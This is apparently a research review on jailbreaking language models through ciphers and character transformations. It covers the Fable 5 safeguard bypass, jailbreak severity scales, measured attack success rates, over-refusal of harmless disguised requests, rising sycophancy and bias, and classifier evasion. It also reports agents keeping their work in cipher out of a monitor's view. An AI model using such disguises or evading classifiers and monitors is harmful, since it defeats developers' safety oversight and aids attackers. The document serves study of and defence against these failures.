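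Anthropic also argued that the bypass had revealed very little. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the better of the two arguments because other researchers with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests. But it covers only the flaws in that report, and the same request applied to other software might have produced something that the weaker models could not.

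The demonstration code is harder to dismiss than the rest. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the code appeared in its fuller account on 30 June. In a list of permitted and blocked uses published soon afterwards, Anthropic put exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. The safeguards therefore seem to have let through a type of activity they were meant to stop, although the failure was trivial in terms of what an attacker would have gained. AI Frontiers is stricter than Anthropic about such cases, arguing that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk areas.

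Anthropic resolved the issue with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after an absence of almost three weeks.

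The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and a different way of asking for the same help might succeed more often. Anthropic also made this repair outside the model, with a filter that it could train and deploy within about two weeks. The quick fix shows how useful filters are in an emergency, but not whether more safety training could have taught the model itself to tell which requests to refuse.

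### Grading a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic soon published its draft scale, which Mitchell (2026) covered on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for the whole industry. The Forum is a nonprofit, and its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the proposal to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The proposed system grades a jailbreak on the capability it provides, its scope and how easily an attacker can deploy it.

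Those criteria closely resemble three of the four in Anthropic's draft, which also counts how easy the technique is to discover. The Forum may weigh them differently, but Anthropic's rules show how such a rating works. Assessors score each criterion and add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may then raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

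Suppose a researcher reports to a company that its model refuses a plain request to look for flaws in a program but complies when the researcher disguises the request. The disguise works for many kinds of flaw, usually on the first try, and a description of it is already online. The jailbreak would score high on breadth, ease of use and discoverability, so its rating would depend on what the model produced.

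| What the disguised request produces | Capability gain | Rating under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that ordinary scanners and other models also find | 0 | CJS-0 |
| A long list of possible flaws, most of them false, which an expert has to check | Low | Above CJS-0, with the level depending on the total |
| Serious flaws that no other available tool can find, in a form useful to experts | 4, the maximum | CJS-4 if the other scores are also at their maximum |

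The model's refusal fails in the same way in all three cases. A scale that gives the first case the lowest rating is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of whether safety training works. A company could receive a hundred reports of successful disguises, rate each one CJS-0 and conclude that it had no serious jailbreaks. Its next model might be much better at finding flaws and still be fooled by the same disguises, which would then be dangerous.

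Anthropic illustrates the reverse process with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a higher rating. Although the model would be doing the same thing, the jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This way of scoring works poorly for weaknesses that many models share. Suppose one disguise works on five equally capable models from five companies. Each company could say that its own jailbreak added nothing, because an attacker could get the same help from the other four. All five cases would score zero, even if the help was dangerous and no model would give it without the disguise. In June, Anthropic avoided this problem by pointing out that other models found the flaws without any bypass. An industry scale would need to compare each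 jailbreak with what other models do without one, or a weakness would look less serious the more widely models shared it.

Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can easily strip out their refusals and use their full capabilities. UK AISI cites estimates that these models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, many jailbreaks of a leading model that rate as severe today would drop to CJS-0 within a year, even if the developer fixed nothing. The institute argues that safeguards are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain and common. How much time they give depends on the effort needed to break the best models, and there is almost none if an expert can break a model in ten minutes with a public technique.

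## Controlled experiments: does refusal follow meaning or wording?

Attackers in contests and red-team exercises usually change several things about a request at once, so it is hard to tell why a disguised request gets past a model. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time. If researchers change the form of a harmful request but keep its meaning, a model that refuses because of meaning should still refuse. If they keep the form but make the meaning harmless, the same model should help. Two studies from September 2026 ran these tests and got seemingly opposite results. In one, models answered disguised harmful requests that they normally refuse, while in the other, models refused nearly all of the disguised harmful requests.

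### Skill and refusal on the same text

In *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Yu and colleagues tested whether eight models' skills and refusals carry over equally well to a new form of text. Their main transformation replaces letters according to a fixed, reversible rule. They designed it to be simple but unlike ordinary language or a conventional cipher, so the models probably had little practice with it in pretraining.

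They measured skill as the share of correct answers on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They measured safety as the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Two other models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, after a program had turned any transformed text back into English, and an answer counted as harmful only if both graders gave it at least 3. With U for the task score and A for the attack success rate, the study compares

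U(transformed) − U(plain) with A(transformed) − A(plain).

If refusals carried over as well as skills do, both differences would be small.

The models first had to learn the transformation. Before any preparation, GPT-4.1 mini could not work with the transformed text, so it got every transformed question wrong and gave no harmful answers. Five models learned by fine-tuning on transformed text. The others learned in context, from about 10,000 tokens of examples at the start of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the main runs, a tenth of this material was harmful requests with harmful answers, all in transformed text.

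| Model | How it learned the transformation | Harmful answers, plain text | Harmful answers, transformed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Fine-tuning | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | Fine-tuning | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 2.3% | 43.0% |
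| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The eighth model, GPT-5.3 Instant, complied with only 1 percent of the transformed harmful requests.

Most models kept most of their skill on transformed text. GPT-4.1 mini scored 10 points lower in general knowledge but slightly higher in science and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash's scores differed by 7 points in general knowledge and by at most 2 in the other subjects. Qwen was the main exception. Its mathematics score fell from 75 to 5 percent, but its harmful answers still rose steeply. Mistral already gave harmful answers so often in plain English that the transformation had little room to increase them.

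These experiments compare each adapted model with itself. Fine-tuning had already lowered GPT-4.1 mini's plain-text score in general knowledge from 79 to 63 percent and raised its attack success rate on plain text from 0 to 13.3 percent.

Answering a multiple-choice question also differs greatly from answering an open-ended harmful request, so a new alphabet might affect the two measures differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the 100 harmful requests as harmless ones with nearly the same structure, length and topic. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became one for an article on protecting them. On four of the fine-tuned models, the transformation reduced success on the harmless versions by 0.7 to 4.4 points, but raised harmful answers to the originals by 51 to 64 points. This comparison is more convincing than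 the benchmark scores because little besides the harm differs between the two sets of requests.

### What the gap depends on

Li and colleagues tested whether harmful training examples explain the gap between plain and transformed requests by fine-tuning Llama3-8B on harmless transformed text only. The model then gave harmful answers to 1.7 percent of plain requests and 40.3 percent of transformed ones. When a fifth of the training material was harmful, the rate for transformed requests rose to 79.7 percent. Harmful examples therefore widen the gap considerably but are not necessary for it. Most of the harmless-only model's remaining answers were not refusals either. In one run that the team sorted by type, 41 percent of answers were compliant, 10 percent were refusals and 49 percent were unclear.

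The same check weakens the headline result for Gemini 3 Flash. With only harmless examples in the prompt, its attack success rate rose from 1 percent on plain text to 11 percent on transformed text, so about three-quarters of the original rise depended on the harmful examples. The attack worked better on Claude 4 Sonnet without the harmful examples. Its rate rose from 0 to 28 percent, more than twice its rate with harmful examples present. Perhaps the harmful examples made Claude more cautious, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

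The gap appears under other transformations too. Two other kinds of substitution produced attack success rates of 73.3 and 66.7 percent on Llama3-8B, close to the 67.7 percent for the original substitution. On Gemini 3 Flash, a transformation that reorders text instead of substituting symbols raised the attack success rate from 1.0 to 23.3 percent, while the model's task scores fell by less than 7 points.

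Li and colleagues added random errors to the transformed text to test whether the model has to understand a request before it can give a harmful answer. As they deleted or replaced more characters, task scores and harmful answers both declined, and both were close to zero at the highest noise level. This would be expected if harmful answers require comprehension. But when they inserted extra characters at a noise level of 30 percent, the model got almost no benchmark questions right and still gave harmful answers to 45 percent of the requests.

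People who read 100 of those answers judged 44 to be at least partly relevant to the request, so the automated graders were not just labeling gibberish as harmful. The model also gave coherent answers to 28 of 100 matched harmless requests. It apparently recovered the gist of the disguised text but not the details, which is enough to write an article but not to solve a mathematics problem. A low benchmark score on disguised text is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot understand a disguised request.

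Li and colleagues also measured sycophancy and bias, which are unrelated to refusal. For sycophancy, they counted how often a model sided with the user's stated opinion against the benchmark's reference answer. The rate rose from 52.0 to 68.7 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 56.0 to 70.3 percent in GPT-4.1 mini. For bias, they used questions that the text gives no basis for answering, such as whether a janitor or a professor did better in high school. The share of stereotyped answers rose from 2.0 to 15.7 percent in Gemini and from 7.3 to 28.7 percent in GPT-4.1 mini.

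Li and colleagues conclude that the gap affects trained good behaviour in general. They may be right, but this is their weakest check. Noticing that a passage lacks the information needed takes careful reading, so a model that reads slightly less well will also guess more. Both models were also exposed to harmful examples during adaptation, which could have affected more than refusals.

### Harmless requests in the same disguise

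Another possible explanation for the 40 percent is that the model learned to always answer transformed text, because every transformed example in the harmless-only training had a helpful answer. This new habit would then have counteracted its earlier tendency to refuse, which may otherwise have carried over. A test to separate these explanations would ideally use models that can already read disguised text but haven't been trained to answer it.

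Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four such models with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They replaced ordinary letters with look-alike characters, which each model could decode at least 88 percent of the time, and added instructions stating that the text was encoded. They also checked eleven papers on transformation attacks and found that hardly any had tested harmless requests with the same transformation.

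| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain | Harmless requests refused, plain | Harmful requests refused, disguised | Harmless requests refused, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Zhang and colleagues define the harm gap as the difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. When requests were disguised, Llama's gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero. It refused harmless requests exactly as often as harmful ones, so its refusals carried no information about what a request meant. Qwen's gap fell from 81 to 61, so its refusals still depended largely on meaning. Testing only harmful requests would miss this difference, because all four models handle the disguise very well by that measure.

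Zhang and colleagues then kept the instructions announcing an encoding but left the requests in ordinary letters. Llama refused 83 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 10 percent without the instructions, so it was reacting mainly to the announcement. The instructions made almost no difference to Qwen, which reacted to the encoded characters themselves. A benchmark that compares a plain request with one that has both the instructions and the encoded text would attribute both effects to the encoding.

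Llama was too lax with a different set of unusual characters, after being far too cautious with the previous set. It refused 59 percent of harmful requests and 41 percent of harmless ones. Qwen refused 86 and 9 percent respectively, close to its rates in plain text.

The two September studies are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues taught their models to answer text in a new form, and the models then answered too often. When Zhang and colleagues gave their models text in a form that looked suspicious, some refused too often. In both cases appearance changed the decision although the meaning stayed the same. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several benchmarks on which models make similar mistakes in ordinary English, refusing safe prompts because of words that look unsafe. Qwen's results show, however, that appearance does not always fully determine the decision, and its influence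 evidently varies by model and disguise.

### Recognising harm inside the model

A model might answer a disguised request because it failed to detect the harm, or despite detecting it. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found two distinct patterns in this activity. Strengthening one led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the other tended to produce refusals without changing the models' assessment of harm.

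Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on Llama3-8B's activity to distinguish plain harmful requests from their harmless counterparts, then applied it without retraining to the transformed versions. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 50 percent is chance. In layers 16 to 20 of the model's 32, the detector scored about 99 percent on plain text and about 80 percent on transformed text. In the first eight layers, it was at chance on transformed text. The model thus represents the harm in a transformed request, but in later layers and less clearly than in a plain one.

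The delay makes sense because the model has to decode the text first. When Li and colleagues switched off what fine-tuning had added to the first eight layers, the share of questions the model decoded correctly fell from 85 to 2 percent. Switching off the additions in any later group of eight layers left at least two-thirds of the decoding intact, though the model solved fewer problems.

A weaker signal inside the model might be unrelated to the harmful answers. To test this, the team gave each model transformed harmful requests and, as it answered, replaced the activity in selected early and middle parts with activity recorded from the same requests in plain English. Harmful answers fell from 52 to 2 percent in the model trained only on harmless text, and from 68 to 8 percent in the model that had also seen harmful examples.

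These very large effects show that adaptation had not destroyed the refusal mechanism, which worked again once it received its usual input. They show less clearly that refusal had failed because the harm signal was faint. Activity copied from a plain request carries everything about that request, including its familiar wording, so the model may simply have been responding to the plain version. Copying in activity from the matched harmless request would be a useful comparison. If that also produced refusals, something other than harm would have to explain them.

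A simpler experiment, which didn't directly manipulate the models' internals, gave a similar result. Li and colleagues trained Llama3-8B to write out each request in plain English before answering it. The attack success rate on transformed requests was then 14.3 percent instead of 40.3 percent. For Gemma-7B, it was 20.7 percent instead of 49.3 percent, not far above the 17.7 percent for plain requests. The models could decode the requests in both conditions, and the meaning was the same, but refusals largely returned when the models wrote the requests in English first.

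However, a model that recognizes harm may still not refuse. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a similar detector could identify harmful intent from a model's middle layers, but 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model had internally marked as dangerous still ended in a harmful answer. A disguise could therefore work by making harm harder for the model to recognize or by making the model less likely to refuse after recognizing it.

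Detectors of this kind can also mislead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that were at least 98 percent accurate on familiar data but did very badly on new collections of harmful prompts. When the team replaced a prompt's harmful content but kept its sentence pattern, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the detectors usually still classed it as malicious, because they had learned phrasings and trigger words. Li and colleagues used matched pairs, which made it hard for their detector to rely on phrasing, but it could still rely on single words. Part of its drop from 99 to 80 percent may therefore have occurred because words it relied on were missing. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain their own results using the model's internals, but withdrew the explanation after finding that their detector had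 learned to recognise individual prompts.

### The first few words of an answer

An older line of research helps to explain why refusals might be so easy to dislodge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training changes mainly the opening of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is

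P(first token | request) × P(the rest | request and first token).

Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second can stay as high as before, and the model will look safe as long as it never makes a bad start.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96 percent of a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." The version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but to only 2 percent when the researchers started its answers with a short apology and refusal. Pretraining had already taught it how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to begin one. On harmful answers, the two versions' token predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful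 answer, the safety-trained model completed it harmfully 42 percent of the time.

The usual training methods make this shortcut likely. People who write example answers do not write responses that begin with harmful help and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Llama-2 and Gemma, the models in this work, are now old, but later research has extended the argument. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that common training methods strongly affect early tokens but leave later predictions close to those of the original model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that safety is also concentrated inside models, including a finding that 5 percent of neurons account for more than 90 percent of the causal effect. A training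 method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text much further into the answer, so safety training need not be this shallow.

Qi and colleagues did not test ciphers, so the link to obfuscation is an inference. If safety training mostly makes an English refusal the likely opening, it may have little influence when the answer should begin in another alphabet. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, models answered harmful requests in transformed text, and refusals returned when the models wrote English first. GPT-5.3 Instant also fits this explanation, as it refused 70 percent of the transformed harmful requests in plain English and only 26 percent in transformed text.

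Shallow training is probably part of the explanation for some models, but it can't be all of it. It does not fit Claude 4 Sonnet, which refused 79 percent of the requests in the new alphabet itself, so a refusal can carry over to a form of text that the model has only just learned. The models that wrote out the request first also refused partway through their output, not in its opening words.

### How well the study answers its critics

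Four of the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all four are old. To see whether size matters, the team repeated the test on two larger open-weight models. Harmful answers rose from 11 to 67 percent in Gemma-4-31B and from 2 to 63 percent in Llama3-70B, while no task score moved by more than 4 points, so small size is not the cause. Age is harder to rule out because the commercial tests date from April 2026, and Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

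The test used only 100 harmful requests, but the main differences are too big for the small sample to matter much. The margin of error on a percentage from 100 independent cases is at most about 10 points, and most of the gaps are around 60. Li and colleagues got nearly the same results for three models on an expanded set of 300, but this is limited extra evidence because the added requests were rewordings of the first 100. Their test on HarmBench, a separate collection covering more kinds of harm, is better evidence. There, GPT-4.1 mini went from 20 to 67 percent and Gemini 3 Flash from 1 to 23 percent.

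The gap was much smaller in three-turn conversations, where Llama3-8B trained only on harmless text gave harmful answers 15.3 percent of the time in transformed text and 12.7 percent in plain text. The large figures may apply mainly to single requests.

Automated grading is another possible source of error. Zhang and colleagues tried a jailbreak grader that flagged 61 to 70 percent of answers to plain, harmless requests, and they decided not to report attack success rates. Li and colleagues had a person check 300 of GPT-4.1 mini's transformed answers. The person agreed with 93 percent of the automated labels and found an attack success rate of 67.7 percent, compared with 70.3 percent from the graders.

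The most serious objection is that fine-tuning erodes safety by itself. Qi and colleagues found that training Llama-2 on harmless dialogue summaries raised its harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. But general erosion should also appear in plain text, and after harmless training Llama3-8B's rate was only 1.7 percent in plain text, compared with 40.3 percent in transformed text. Li and colleagues also found that adding plain English refusals to the training material barely changed the transformed rate (38.3 percent), while adding the same refusals in transformed text reduced it to 8.3 percent. The in-context results also help answer the objection, because Gemini and Claude showed a gap without any change to their weights.

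These checks rule out a general loss of safety. They are less decisive against the possibility that the model learned to answer everything in the new alphabet, because transformed refusals would break that habit too. Even the in-context examples were all answered. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since an attacker who can teach a model the transformation will also teach the habit. But it matters for the theory, because a model that learned to read a cipher in pretraining was not taught this habit, so the 40 percent figure does not predict how it would behave.

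None of the checks addresses the last objection, that every transformation in the study works on characters, a limit Li and colleagues acknowledge. Research on languages offers a partial parallel. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether the internal pattern that drives refusals in one language also controls them in others. According to the summary in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), it does, but models remain open to jailbreaks across languages because they often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. This is much like the Llama3-8B result, where the refusal mechanism works but the signal that triggers it is weaker. The newer study adds that patterns taken from languages with very weak safety do not reliably control refusals in any language, so rare languages may differ from common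 ones in more than the strength of the signal. Neither study bears on verse or other changes of style.

### Reasoning and inspection by the provider

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning and provider-side inspection can keep the gap from showing in a model's answers. Reasoning could plausibly work the same way as writing out the request in English, if the model decodes the text in its chain of thought and then refuses the request. The evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3 Flash ran with its default reasoning settings and still failed more often than the other commercial models that learned in context. The study did not test the same model with reasoning on and off, whereas Cisco did so with Grok in conversation.

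Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 show clearer signs of provider-side inspection. When Li and colleagues sent them the same kind of prompts, the service returned empty messages marked as refusals. They attribute this to a change in Anthropic's filtering after Claude 4 Sonnet, and they left both models out of their results. They warn that a filter can hide a gap in the model behind it, but a blocked test is not evidence that the newer models have such a gap. If the service blocks harmless questions in transformed text just as readily, it has the same problem as Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 99 percent of all prompts.

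## Experiments on capability: do stronger models resist or comply more?

The September experiments used disguises that the models could already read or that the researchers taught them. Outside the laboratory, whether a model can read a disguise depends largely on how capable it is, and there are two opposite predictions about stronger models. One is that they will comply more, because they can read more disguises. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) starts from a hypothesis of this kind, that any ability to decrypt text creates new safety problems. The other is that they will resist more, because a model that understands a request better should also be better at recognising harm in it.

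Suppose a model can read a share r of disguised harmful requests and refuses a share s of those it reads. The share that gets a harmful answer is then

r × (1 − s).

A weak model that can read 20 percent of the obfuscated requests and refuses none of them gives harmful answers to 20 percent of the total. If its successor can read 90 percent, it has to refuse about 78 percent of those to keep the harmful-answer rate at 20 percent. Few people doubt that more capable models can read more of the requests, but they disagree about how capability affects the share of those requests that models refuse.

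Refusal rates don't directly measure how well a model judges whether a request is harmful, because a model may also refuse text that it can't read. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B could not decode a set of unusual characters, and it refused every request written in them, harmful or harmless. A stronger model that could read those characters could not refuse more of the harmful requests, so it might look less safe even if its judgement were much better.

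### Which disguises models can read

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports tests of GPT-4 on all 25 possible letter shifts. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for the three shifts that are most common in web text, and less than 3 percent for any other. The procedure is the same for every shift, so GPT-4 had evidently learned the familiar cases better than the rule. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), working step by step raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 32 percent. Without it, accuracy was zero on most shifts.

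Later models trained to reason narrowed the gap between common and rare ciphers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1 on one common shift cipher and one rare one. It did about equally well on both when the hidden message was likely English text, but worse on the rare shift when the message was improbable. It also used far more thinking tokens on the rare shift. Harmful requests are mostly ordinary sentences, so they are probably among the easier messages to decode.

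Language models find it harder to reason in a cipher than to decode it. In *All Code, No Thought*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) trained and prompted up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers and measured their accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy could drop significantly even in ciphers that the models translated accurately into English. Leading models reasoned well in a well-known letter-shift cipher but struggled with lesser-known ones. Models tended to reason better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, and extra fine-tuning improved their reasoning only slowly.

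A model can therefore read more disguises than it can reason in. When a request is in a rare cipher, the model does best to translate it and reason in English, the step that largely restored refusals in Li and colleagues' experiments. On this account, the most dangerous disguise would be one common enough for the model to reason in but missing from its safety training.

Models' ability to read obfuscated text also has limits. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model could not undo an unknown letter substitution in an unknown language. It kept guessing that the hidden text was English when it was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. Most attackers set an easier task, though, because they want the model to understand them.

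### The jailbreak tax

Even if a model reads a disguise and complies, its answer may be worse than its answer to a plain question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes rare expertise, so they made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. They defined

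jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy,

where the baseline is the model before it learned to refuse, and the jailbroken accuracy leaves out refusals. A model that normally scores 80 percent and scores 60 percent when jailbroken pays a tax of 25 percent. Attacks with similar success rates turned out to have very different taxes. Some cost almost nothing, while others that substantially rewrote the prompt cost up to 92 percent of the model's accuracy in mathematics.

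In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much jailbreaks reduced the capabilities of five of the company's models, released over about a year. They collected 28 jailbreaks, of which 19 used ciphers and the rest used methods such as role play and injected instructions. Most of the 28 came from bug-bounty hunters and professional red-teamers, so they were closer to real attacks than the usual academic collections. The team tested each jailbreak on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten prompting styles each time and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

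| Model | Difficult science, plain | Difficult science, jailbroken | Biology knowledge, plain | Biology knowledge, jailbroken | Average loss on all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 11.8% |
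| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 7.7% |

The last column gives the loss as a share of the plain score. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent at maximum effort, mostly because its accuracy on a DNA cloning test fell from 97.0 to 73.2 percent. Its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5 percent.

Better decoding seems to explain much of the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on the difficult science questions, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly in Sonnet 4 and stronger models, while the loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually, and a few ciphers remained hard for every model. Longer disguises generally reduced accuracy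 more. Accuracy also fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on recall questions, perhaps because decoding and reasoning compete for the same capacity, though the team did not test this explanation.

These figures measure the quality of answers to harmless questions, which the models had no good reason to refuse. They show how good an answer an attacker would get from a successful jailbreak, but not how often one would succeed. In the formula, they are good evidence that r rises with capability and almost no evidence about s.

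Refusals could still have affected the figures. Nikolić and colleagues excluded refusals from their accuracy scores, but Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers as a share of all questions, so a model that refused odd-looking text would appear to have a higher tax. If Haiku 4.5 refused encoded text as readily as Llama-3.1-8B did, part of its 33.1 percent would come from over-refusal. The correlation with decoding suggests that failure to read the text was the larger problem. Zhu and colleagues also tested only one company's models, although they expect the trend to hold for others.

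Jailbreaks reduced performance much more when the model worked as an agent. In a preliminary test, the team gave multi-step biology tasks to a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6 and applied nine jailbreaks. The average loss was 40 percent, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the same model on single questions. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text, where a monitor could read it. The team therefore pushed it to keep writing in cipher, but it did so only part of the time.

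The only jailbreak that barely reduced the agent's performance, by 1.7 percent, was a letter shift common on the web, as we would expect from Guo and colleagues' results. But the jailbreaks without ciphers also reduced performance by more than 10 percent each, so thinking in cipher can't account for the whole loss.

### What the deployed classifier caught

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreaks could get past Anthropic's deployed classifier. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that the classifier protects, and counted the exchanges that the classifier failed to block. The classifier blocked nearly all attempts with most of the jailbreaks, including most of the ciphers. Some complex ciphers got past it 52 to 92 percent of the time, but they also reduced the model's capability by roughly a third. One automatically optimised attack, however,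 evaded the classifier almost every time with very little loss of accuracy.

An attack can get past the classifier without producing a harmful answer. The classifier judged the request and the answer together, and if the model misread the cipher or refused, there may have been nothing harmful in the answer to block. This could explain some of the apparent evasions by complex ciphers. The sample is also only 25 prompts, so a rate of 52 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

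Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. This seems right, given how quickly the tax shrank from Haiku to Opus. Some ciphers stayed hard for every model, which still gives some protection, but a model that is better at reading them could lose that protection even if the attack stays the same.

### More time to think

A model can also become more capable by thinking for longer before it answers. In the OpenAI paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) observed that larger pretraining runs had done little to make models harder to attack. They tested whether more thinking would do better, using o1-preview and o1-mini. In one typical task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore an inserted instruction to answer 42. The attack worked less often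 as the model thought more, and in many tests the success rate fell close to zero.

In some of these tests, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the model thought more. With very little thinking, the model could not work out what the attacker wanted. With somewhat more, it understood and complied, and with even more, it resisted. Both predictions about capability were correct for the same model, at different amounts of thinking.

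The results for harmful requests were mixed. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each successful attack at the lowest thinking level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. But an automated attacker that could reword the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the rewording removed the obvious bad intent and left a question that OpenAI's policy arguably allowed. A cipher leaves the bad intent plain once the model has decoded the request, so thinking may help more against ciphers than against rewording.

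Later work found that the benefit of longer thinking depends on the task. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the thinking of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more thinking, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35 percent of inserted instructions to ignoring about 75 percent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent however long it thought. Longer thinking also put more harmful material into the reasoning, which users of open models can read even if the final answer is a refusal.

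Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, offer an explanation for such weak effects. They trained a simple detector on the internal activity of four open models at the first token of their thinking, and it could predict fairly reliably from that activity alone whether the model would refuse. Turning thinking on left the usual decision unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. Three models became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, and one refused more of both, so none improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

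Reasoning may matter more when a request is disguised, because a model has to work out what is being asked before it can judge it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete pieces that the model had to put together. They counted a reply as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request. When GPT-oss-120b received only the pieces, its share of safe replies rose from 72 percent at low reasoning effort to 92 percent at high effort. When the pieces were scattered through a long text, the share rose from 12 to 63 percent.

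The reasoning of a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, suggests why. Between low and high reasoning effort, the share of replies that were harmful because the model had put the pieces together without recognising the harm fell from 72.7 to 13.0 percent. The share in which it gave a warning and then complied anyway fell less, from 20.3 to 10.0 percent. More thinking seems to have improved the model's ability to recognise harm more than its willingness to refuse once it had recognised the harm.

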